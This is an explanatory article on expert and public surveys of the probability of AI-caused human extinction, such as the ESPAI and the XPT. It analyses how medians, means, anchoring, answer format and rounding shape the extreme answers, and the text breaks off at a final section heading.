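# Extreme probabilities in expert surveys about AI catastrophe: sincere outliers, anchoring and misreadings

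## What do the surveys ask, and how many respondents give very high probabilities?

In surveys on AI risk, people who know the field estimate the probability of human extinction, or of a disaster of comparable size, as a percentage. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, sends to researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts and how accurate they are, has put related questions to AI specialists, experts on other catastrophic risks, and "superforecasters", people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

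People usually quote a single summary number from a survey, and the choice of number matters a good deal. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,321 researchers answered the most general question about extinction. Their median answer was 5% and their mean answer was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of an audience at Harvard. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave high answers.

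The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five respondents answer 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, which match the published figures. If the last person answers 10% instead of 60%, the median stays at 5% but the mean drops to 6.2%. In a right-skewed set of answers like the first one, most are low and a few are much higher, which raises the mean.

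Very low answers have little effect on the mean or median. If the first respondent had answered one in a million instead of 1%, a probability ten thousand times smaller, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 16.0% and the median would not change.

Some readers also misread the median. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace had to explain that a median of 5% means the middle respondent puts the chance of disaster at 5%, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster. In the 2022 data she was discussing, nearly half the respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

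### The wording, and who gets which question

Everyone who completes the ESPAI is asked about human extinction twice. The first question is about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity: "extremely good" (for example, a fast rise in human flourishing), mildly good, roughly neutral, mildly bad, and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

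The second occasion comes near the end of the survey and has three versions, whose texts AI Impacts gives in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in the cause or the period:

- the general version names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit;
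- the loss-of-control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems";
- the 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts introduced the general and loss-of-control versions in 2022 and the 100-year version in 2023. Each respondent gets one version at random. In 2023 about half the sample got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. The three groups together come to 2,637 people, or 95% of the 2,778 who took part, so some critics were wrong to conclude from the smaller counts that most people had skipped the question. Of all participants, 97% answered the five-outcome question.

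Random assignment gives the groups a similar mix of people, so a difference between their answers comes from either the wording or chance.

Two features of the wording affect what a high answer can mean. The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will be built, but the extinction questions do not. A researcher who thinks HLMI would probably be fatal but will never be built could consistently answer 60% for "extremely bad" in the first question and 1% in the second. AI Impacts also included the word "disempowerment" to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a given answer is about everyone dying, which AI Impacts lists among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments.

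### Results from 2016 to 2024

The main source for 2022 and 2023 is the journal paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). For 2016, Grace (2017) published a chart of individual answers in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of arguments about AI risk, quotes the mean for the 100-year version.

AI Impacts collected the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the survey's risk figures. It also reported that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10%), and that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

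| Wave | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Worst of five outcomes | 355 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Worst of five outcomes | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | Worst of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
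| 2023 | Loss of control | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 2023 | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| 2024 | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | All three versions pooled | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

The medians look steady until 2024, when the general one doubles from 5% to 10%. A shift of four or five percentage points in the sample was enough to cause this, because a great many researchers answer exactly 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other as soon as more than half answer 10% or higher. That share was about 47% in 2023 (across the three versions, weighted by number of answers) and 51% in 2024.

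The same arithmetic explains why, in the 2023 column, the median is 10% for extinction through loss of control but 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. The first is one way the second could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The share of respondents answering 10% or more was 51% for the first question and 47% for the second, a difference that could be chance with groups of this size. AI Impacts takes the broad agreement of the four questions as a sign that the finding is robust. That seems fair for the claim it makes, which is that the middle researcher puts at least 5% on something like extinction.

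The means are harder to reconcile. In 2023 the same population averaged 9% on the worst of the five outcomes and 16.2% on the general extinction question. If anything, one would expect the reverse, because the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI arrives and the general question does not. The two averages are consistent only if many respondents expected the catastrophe to come from AI short of HLMI, or did not regard permanent disempowerment as "extremely bad". The gap could also come from the answer format, if people give lower probabilities when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they enter a single number.

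### The size of the high tail

AI Impacts has published a count, for two survey waves, of the respondents who put 50% or more on the worst outcome in the five-outcome question. Their share rose from 3% in 2016 (roughly 11 of 355) to 9% in 2022 (roughly 50 of 559). The increase is about four times its standard error, so sampling variation is a poor explanation for it.

The tail did not keep growing on that question. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people remained at 50% or above. Let $t$ be the share answering 10% or more and $s$ the share answering 50% or more. Suppose that answers between 10% and 50% average 17%, that answers of 50% or more average 65%, and that everyone below 10% together adds a small amount $b$ to the mean, somewhere between 1.1 and 1.4 points.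 Then, in percentage points,

$$\text{mean} = b + 17(t - s) + 65s$$

For 2022 the equation is $14 = 1.2 + 17(0.48 - s) + 65s$, which gives $s$ of about 10%, close to the 9% that AI Impacts counted. This calibrates the equation rather than testing it, because 17 and 65 are assumptions that happen to suit the 2022 figures. For 2023 the same equation, with a mean of 9 and $t$ of 0.38, gives a share of 2% or 3%, the same level as in 2016. Even without any assumption about averages, a mean of 9% implies that at most about 12% of respondents answered 50% or above.

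A much larger share of respondents gave high probabilities on the general extinction question. A mean of 16.2% and a $t$ of 0.47 imply that around 15% of the 2023 respondents answered 50% or more. The pooled figures for 2024 imply around 18%. Assuming averages of 20% and 70% instead of 17% and 65%, the estimates fall to 11% and 14%. So roughly one researcher in seven, with a wide margin either way, gave a probability of 50% or more for extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised 2023 answers online, and a direct count from them would replace the estimate for that year.

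Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents to the 2024 survey answered 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania read from a chart of the same survey that the lowest quarter of answers were 1% or below and the highest was 100%. Given the pooled mean of 18.2%, the top quarter of respondents must have averaged between 36% and 60%, and the bottom quarter at most 1%. These averages differ by a factor of at least 36, even though both groups work in the same profession and answered the same questions in the same month.

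Individual answers are more mixed than the averages suggest. Grace and colleagues plotted a random 800 of the 2023 responses to the five-outcome question. Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68%, and nearly half of that group still gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". It is therefore ordinary for a broadly hopeful respondent to put 10% on the worst outcome, though an answer of 60% is unusually high.

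People concerned about AI risk may have been more likely to take the survey, which would inflate the tail of very high probabilities. AI Impacts has a good reply to this concern where the median is involved. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk; 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey; and respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as the whole sample. The reply is weaker for the tail. About 10% of respondents said that this impact was a particular interest of theirs, and people who had thought more about it tended to give somewhat higher probabilities. A group of that size can barely shift the median, but it could supply a large part of a tail that is only 10% or 15% of the sample. If its members were also more likely to respond, high answers would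 be more common in the survey than in the profession, though this would not show that those answers are mistaken.

High answers are typical among people who seek the subject out. The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees before a public event on AI existential risk, and its first question was adapted from the general ESPAI question. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the difference from the ESPAI figures to a combination of a self-selected audience, answer bands instead of a free numerical response, a slightly altered question, and more than two years of progress in AI.

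Smaller and more public samples also contain both extremes. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that, before 2050, advanced AI would wipe out humanity or cause a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"). Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others declined to give an estimate because too little is known. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures for well-known people, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01% for the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. These figures rest on different definitions of disaster,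 so the list is better evidence that extreme views exist than of how far apart any two people are.

### The low end

In terms of odds, LeCun's figure is at least as extreme as Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy's 99.9% means odds of about a thousand to one in favour of disaster, while LeCun's figure of below 0.01% means odds of at least ten thousand to one against it. Surveys with a percentage box tend to hide very low estimates, since a person who puts the risk at one in a million will often type 0 or 1. Grace has written that she would not be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds that this has no effect on the median and almost none on the mean, as the example of the five invented respondents showed.

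The low end is easier to see in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for various catastrophes and then spent time trying to change each other's minds. Grace and colleagues report these medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
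|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The median AI expert gave a probability about eight times that of the median superforecaster. The intervals are wide because the groups were small (88 superforecasters, a total of 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general). Extinction by 2100 is also a narrower event than the one in the ESPAI, since it has an end date and doesn't mention disempowerment. That alone should lead to lower probabilities.

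Within the tournament, individual estimates varied much more than the group medians. Among domain experts and superforecasters combined, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million or lower and the 95th was 37%. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, then, the highest estimate is hundreds of thousands of times the lowest. Most of that ratio comes from differences below 1%, which would be hard to see on a scale from 0 to 100.

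The median has not been 5% in every survey of AI researchers. In 2019 another team asked 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the same five outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, as Grace and colleagues note when comparing earlier surveys with their own.

The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks these opinions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek that September. Bloomberg, relying on the institute's work as the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone, concluded "probably not", but with odds that remain worryingly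 high. The LEAP question covers catastrophes short of extinction, but it leaves out a bloodless loss of human power, which the ESPAI question includes, so a respondent could reasonably give the higher number to either question.

Respondents may answer 60%, or one in a million, for several reasons. They may believe it, as the Chalmers professors presumably do. The answer format may have pushed the number up or down. Someone with no clear opinion may answer 50% to mean "who knows". Someone else may misread "disempowerment" and give, for example, the chance that AI puts most people out of work. And some respondents will have been careless, typing a wrong digit or rushing to collect the $50 that AI Impacts pays for a completed survey. Grace and colleagues removed only two answers from the 2023 extinction questions, both because they were outside the range 0 to 100, so a careless 90% counts as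 much in the published mean as a considered one.

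## Do the wording and the answer format pull people's numbers up or down?

Most people work out a probability of human extinction only when a survey asks for one, and a number in the text, the answer scale or the list of options can change their answer.

Question wording and format affect AI researchers' answers too. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely it was that HLMI would be feasible by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Another set of respondents, asked when machines could do every occupation rather than every task, gave a 50% date of 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. They first had to think of a job that would be among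 the last to be automated, which may have made them focus on hard cases, though Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap. But answers stayed the same when the survey team added an example about biased AI to its definition of safety research for half the sample.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move toward a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. The classic demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. That 20-point difference is about 36% of the 55-point gap between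 the two wheel numbers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value, and stop too soon. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued for selective recall, in which a person who considers whether the answer could be 65% recalls facts that would fit 65% and still has them in mind when making the estimate. Either mechanism could work on a question about extinction. Someone who has just considered whether the risk is as high as 50% might adjust down too little from 50%, or might still be thinking of ways AI could kill everyone when they give their estimate.

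Anchoring is among the more reliable findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced clear effects, larger than in the original studies. Expertise offers limited protection. Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll dice loaded to total 3 or 9 before choosing a sentence in months for a shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a roll of 3 and about eight after a roll of 9.

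In all of these experiments, people had to compare the anchor with the quantity they were estimating. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported such effects in 2008, for example from the number in a restaurant's name, but David Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little sign of them in larger experiments. The ESPAI extinction questions contain no probability for comparison, so any anchoring would have to be less direct, through the answer scale or numbers the respondent saw earlier.

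### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a very large effect of this kind by running a second survey alongside the XPT. Williams, writing with the institute, describes the survey's main public sample as 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from all causes by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

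In a follow-up with respondents from the same sample, the institute changed the procedure. It first showed them the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. In the tournament's report, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) give the medians as 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Some retellings mistakenly give the AI figure for extinction in general.

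| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers were far lower in the second survey, but the ratio between them changed much less. AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with everything else that might end humanity, but hardly any sense of the absolute size of either risk.

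The 5% figure also appears in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study of 395 people in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. For extinction from AI alone by 2100, Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of about 15% from its earlier work with US respondents, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the 2% in the XPT's public survey. Percentages from the public therefore vary a good deal between surveys, but by far less than a factor of 600,000.

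The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so the experiment cannot show which mattered, though there is a case for each. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, and a respondent who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose a number near the bottom. In the "1 in X" format, X has no upper limit. The format can also change how large a probability feels. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming and "0.1%" sounds trivial, a person who thinks extinction very unlikely will need a much larger X to convey that.

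How far the answers fell suggests that the examples pulled them down. The median X for extinction from all causes was larger than the 10 million for a newborn becoming president, so the typical respondent rated human extinction as slightly less likely than one of the rarest events on the list. This is what we would expect if people looked for a familiar event to compare it with. Difficulty with the percentage scale is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because some evidence suggests the scale did not stop people from giving tiny numbers. In the tournament's data, the public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was about 0.001%, which can only be entered using decimals.

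A better experiment would separate the two changes by randomly assigning people to answer in percent or as 1 in X and, independently, to see rare events (lightning, presidents), common events (a die landing on five, at 1 in 6) or no examples. If the format matters most, 1-in-X answers should be low whichever examples people see. Rare examples should also lower answers given in percent if the examples matter most. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed finding and validating better methods for low-probability forecasts among the topics it wanted to study.

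### Does AI Impacts have an answer?

AI Impacts discusses the XPT result in its methodology FAQ, under the question of whether people who say 5% mean a much smaller chance. It thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for its own survey. A respondent whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels bound to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. If 5% meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would also be hard to explain. Grace finds it strange to suppose that these too are confused attempts to express a minuscule number, and equally strange to suppose that beliefs cluster above 10% and near zero with few in between.

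She adds that, to her knowledge, only one study has observed the effect. Its respondents were members of the public, and even if the effect turned out to be common among people with a quantitative education, we still wouldn't know which format gives more reliable answers. Finally, if people readily moved to tiny numbers and stayed there, we would expect those who think hard about AI risk to have done so already. But in the ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

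The argument about whole numbers is convincing against the worry that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and round it up. It is less convincing against the worry, suggested by anchoring research, that they have no probability in mind and put one together from whatever cues are available, since 5% would then not be a rounded version of a smaller number. The many answers above 10% show that a large number of researchers consider the risk substantial, but the same sample can also include people who answered 5% and would have answered quite differently in another format.

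The argument that relies on people who have thought hard about the risk is even weaker. People who decide early that a risk is negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it, so those who have thought about it a lot will lean towards worry, whatever effect thinking has.

AI Impacts describes the example odds in a footnote but does not address the charge that they were themselves anchors. That charge would partly help its case. If the examples of lightning strikes and future presidents pulled answers down, as the wheel of fortune shifted estimates of United Nations membership, then 1 in 15 million is a poor guide to what people believe. But the charge also undermines the original 5%, because respondents whose answers can fall by a factor of 750,000 between one survey and the next had no firm belief behind that figure either. The sensible conclusion is that neither number is a good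 measure of what that public sample believed.

How much the answer format affects AI researchers is an open question. The effect should be smaller than for the public, because researchers are more used to probabilities and many had views on the subject before the survey. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of 750, a thousandth of the factor for the public, a median of 5% would fall to about 0.007%. This would be easy to test, since the ESPAI already assigns its extinction questions at random and could give one group of a few hundred people the 1-in-X format.

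### Shares that must add to 100%

The five-outcome question can also pull answers towards 20%, the share each outcome would get if the 100% were divided equally. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) showed that people drift towards equal shares across whatever options a question lists, so their answers depend on how it divides up the possibilities. This bias is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. If AI Impacts split "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes", equal shares would raise the total for the two from 20% to 33%, even if nobody's knowledge of AI had changed.

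A question that asks for one number also has a partition, usually an implicit one. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked how likely it was that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week. That wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday being hottest or not, and a starting point of one half. When they asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, the wording suggested seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh, and the answers were lower. By this reasoning, the ESPAI's general extinction question, where the event either happens or doesn't, should pull answers towards 50%, and the five-outcome question towards 20%.

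That bears on a puzzle in the 2023 results, where the mean was 16.2% on the general question and only 9% on "extremely bad". Fox and Rottenstreich's model gives a way to check whether partition dependence could account for the difference. Let $E$ be the odds that a person's evidence supports, $n_A$ the number of listed options that count as the event, $n_B$ the number that don't, and $\lambda$ the weight on the evidence, between 0 and 1. The odds the person states are then

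$$O = \left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)^{1-\lambda} E^{\lambda}$$

The ratio $n_A/n_B$ is 1 for the general question and 1/4 for the five-outcome question. If people give equal weight to the evidence and the partition ($\lambda = 0.5$), the odds a person states on the five-outcome question should be half those they state on the general question. An answer of 20% on the general question would become 11%, and 60% would become 43%. Halving the odds across the rough spread of general answers estimated earlier, with about 15% of respondents at 50% or above, lowers the mean from 16.2% to roughly 11%, most of the way to 9%.

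The medians fit partition dependence less well. Halving the odds would lower a median of 5% to about 2.6%, but the median was 5% on both questions. People tend to give round answers, which could hide part of such a shift, so partition dependence plausibly contributed to the lower mean but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Most researchers also don't stay close to equal shares of 20% per outcome. A median of 5% is a quarter of that share, and in the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the medians for the five outcomes ranged from 27% for "on balance good" to 2% for "extremely bad". Someone who believed the risk was one in a million but drifted slightly towards 20% could end up answering 1% or 2%. The same drift would lower the answer of someone who believed the risk was 80%. A high answer to the five-outcome question is therefore stronger evidence of a high belief than the same answer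 to the general question.

### A narrower cause with a higher median

Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) developed support theory to explain why the description of an event changes its judged probability. On their account people judge the support for a description, meaning how much evidence comes to mind for it, and the probability follows from a comparison with the support for the alternative:

$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(\text{not } A)}$$

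A general description tends to bring less to mind than a list of what it covers. When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death, one group put 58% on natural causes. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. Listing the parts like this is called unpacking.

Naming a specific cause can even make people rate an event as more likely than the same event with no cause given. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1983 with participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and their average was 0.14%. The other half estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, although the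 two events together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

The ESPAI has a similar pair of questions. The loss-of-control question names a narrower cause than the general question, yet its median answer was higher in both 2022 and 2023, at 10% compared with 5%. The medians exaggerate the difference. In 2023, the shares of respondents answering 10% or more differed by only four percentage points, about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could have produced that gap.

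Even a tie would be odd, because answers to the narrower question should be lower unless researchers think that almost all of the danger comes from loss of control and none from misuse or war. Researchers did respond to a time limit. The share giving 10% or more fell from 47% to 41% when the question specified the next 100 years, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Restricting the cause did not lower the answers in the same way. Unpacking explains this well, because mentioning loss of control suggests how the disaster could happen, while a time limit does not. AI Impacts could test this explanation by showing one group a list of causes (loss of control, deliberate misuse, war between states with advanced AI) before the general question and comparing its answers with those of a group that sees no list.

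### Do public figures' numbers act as anchors?

Respondents may also have a number in mind before they start the survey. Many well-known people have given a probability of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, put it at 10% in September 2026. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, so Hinton's figure could only affect a later wave, but earlier estimates from public figures could have affected the 2024 answers.

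There is little direct evidence, and the Harvard study described earlier comes closest. Kestin and Soares (2026) repeated their survey after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. But the event included a two-sided conversation and audience questions, so arguments could account for the whole rise, and no comparison group heard the arguments without learning how confident the speaker was.

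The ESPAI results give little support to the idea that publicly stated probabilities strongly influence respondents' answers. The median for the worst of the five outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when public percentages for AI catastrophe were much rarer. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, AI risk became front-page news and two open letters about it were widely signed, yet the mean on that question fell from 14% to 9%. The 2024 increase could reflect public figures' numbers, but it could equally reflect another fourteen months of progress in AI or a change in who responded.

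The 2023 data may already allow a more telling check. Researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents to give dates for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% shown on the screen, and the other half to give probabilities for dates they were shown. Each person kept the same format throughout, so if seeing those percentages anchors later answers, the two halves may differ on the extinction questions near the end. With about 1,300 people in each half, a difference of two or three percentage points between the means should be detectable. The test would be imperfect because the second half had more practice in typing probabilities.

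Testing Hinton's influence in particular would take an experiment in which some respondents see his 10% before answering, others see an equally famous scientist's 1% or 90%, others see a random number labelled as random, and a last group sees nothing. If the random number moved answers as much as the scientists' numbers did, that would be anchoring. If only the scientists' numbers had an effect, it would be better described as deference to people who may know more, which is a reasonable way to form an opinion. The analysis should cover more than the median, because about half of respondents already answer 10% or above. A reminder of Hinton's figure could therefore lead a few people to write 10% instead of 5%, which could double the median without adding any high answers.

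### Could any of these effects produce an answer of 90%?

Someone who believes the risk is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would have to multiply those odds by 171 to reach 90%. The table shows how effects of the sizes discussed above would change three different beliefs. The anchoring rows move each belief 36% of the way to the anchor, as in the wheel experiment, and the partition rows use a weight of one half.

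| Influence | Belief of 0.1% | Belief of 5% | Belief of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor of 10% | 3.7% | 6.8% | 42% |
| Anchor of 99.9% | 36% | 40% | 75% |
| Single question, pull towards 50% | 3.1% | 19% | 55% |
| Five outcomes, pull towards 20% | 1.6% | 10% | 38% |

These assumptions favour large effects, because the wheel experiment made people compare their answer with the anchor and specialists should drift less towards equal shares. Even so, no figure in the table reaches 90%. An anchor as extreme as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% could raise a sceptic's answer to between 30% and 40%, and the answer of someone who already leaned towards disaster to between 70% and 80%. Hinton's 10% would lower the answer of anyone who started higher. Partition dependence cannot raise a low estimate above 50% on the general question or above 20% on the five-outcome one, and it lowers high estimates. A respondent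 who did not adjust from equal shares at all would answer exactly 50% on the general question, so the format alone could produce some answers of 50%.

The effect of unpacking has no fixed upper limit, and a vivid enough scenario might raise someone's estimate a lot. But the measured effects are modest, with a ratio of about 1.3 for the causes of death, about 3 among the forecasters, and at most a doubling of the median in the ESPAI. Even a threefold increase would raise an estimate of 5% only to 15%.

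These influences matter far more for low probabilities. A belief of 0.1% can easily become an answer of 2% or 4%, and the switch to odds moved the public's median by five or six orders of magnitude. This may well be why so few ESPAI respondents give answers as low as those of the most sceptical superforecasters, but it explains little about answers of 90%.

Switching to odds of the form "1 in X" would remove most of the high tail of answers, even if nobody changed their mind. If X must be a whole number, the highest available probabilities are 1 in 1, which is certainty, and 1 in 2, so a researcher who believes the risk is 90% could not report it.

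## What do round answers such as 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% mean?

People asked for a probability usually give a round number such as 5%, 10% or 50% rather than 7% or 43%, a pattern called heaping. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents put at least 5% on the worst of the five outcomes, and 38% put at least 10% on it. So 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and since few people write 6% or 8%, nearly all of them must have answered exactly 5%.

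Some of those people presumably believe the probability is very close to 5%. Others might accept anything from 3% to 7%, and a few may have no number in mind. Readers can't tell which is true of a person from one answer, but that person's other answers can help.

### Inferring rounding from a person's other answers

Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari developed a method for interpreting rounded answers in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). They used the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of many events, such as living to 75. They inferred how coarsely each person rounds from all the percentages that person gave, then replaced each answer with the range of beliefs it could stand for.

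A respondent whose answers are all multiples of 10, such as 20%, 70%, 40% and 10%, may be rounding to the nearest 10. If so, the answer "10%" could stand for any belief from 5% to 15%. The same answer from someone who also writes 12% and 37% stands for a much narrower range.

| The person's answers | "0%" could mean | "10%" could mean | "50%" could mean | "100%" could mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
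| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 0–25% | not used | 25–75% | 75–100% |
| Multiples of 10 | 0–5% | 5–15% | 45–55% | 95–100% |
| Multiples of 5 | 0–2.5% | 7.5–12.5% | 47.5–52.5% | 97.5–100% |
| Any whole number | 0–0.5% | 9.5–10.5% | 49.5–50.5% | 99.5–100% |

Rounding of this kind cannot turn a low estimate into an answer of 90%. Even the person in the table who rounds most coarsely, using only 0%, 50% and 100%, must believe the risk is at least 75% to answer 100%. An answer of 50% is a less reliable guide to what someone believes, because the same person could give it while believing the risk is 25%.

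Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) followed respondents over several waves of one survey in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. Someone who writes 40% and 70% for ordinary events may therefore still distinguish 1% from 3%. Rounding also varied with the subject of the question, so the economists inferred it separately for different subjects and parts of the scale.

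The method suits the ESPAI well, at least for half of its sample. In 2023, the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates typed three percentages for each of four AI tasks, so they had given 12 answers before they reached the extinction question. A respondent who used only multiples of 10 in all 12 and then answered 10% on extinction probably meant something vaguer than one who also answered 10% but had earlier written 3%, 15% and 98%. The other half typed years instead, so their rounding is harder to infer. The inference is also less reliable than in the Health and Retirement Study, because people may round differently when they think about human extinction than when they think about robots folding laundry.

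The data cleaning also added a little rounding. For example, Grace and colleagues changed the answer "<20" to 20, so an upper limit was recorded as an estimate.

Rounding assumes that there is a precise belief to round. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, a separate study of older Americans' expectations about dementia, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked people whether they had an exact number or a range in mind, and nearly half had a range. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general ESPAI question and had each give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The ESPAI could ask researchers for the same two bounds. At present it records the same 10% for a researcher whose bounds would be 8% and 12% as for one whose bounds would be 0.1% and 60%, although these are very different opinions.

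### "Fifty-fifty"

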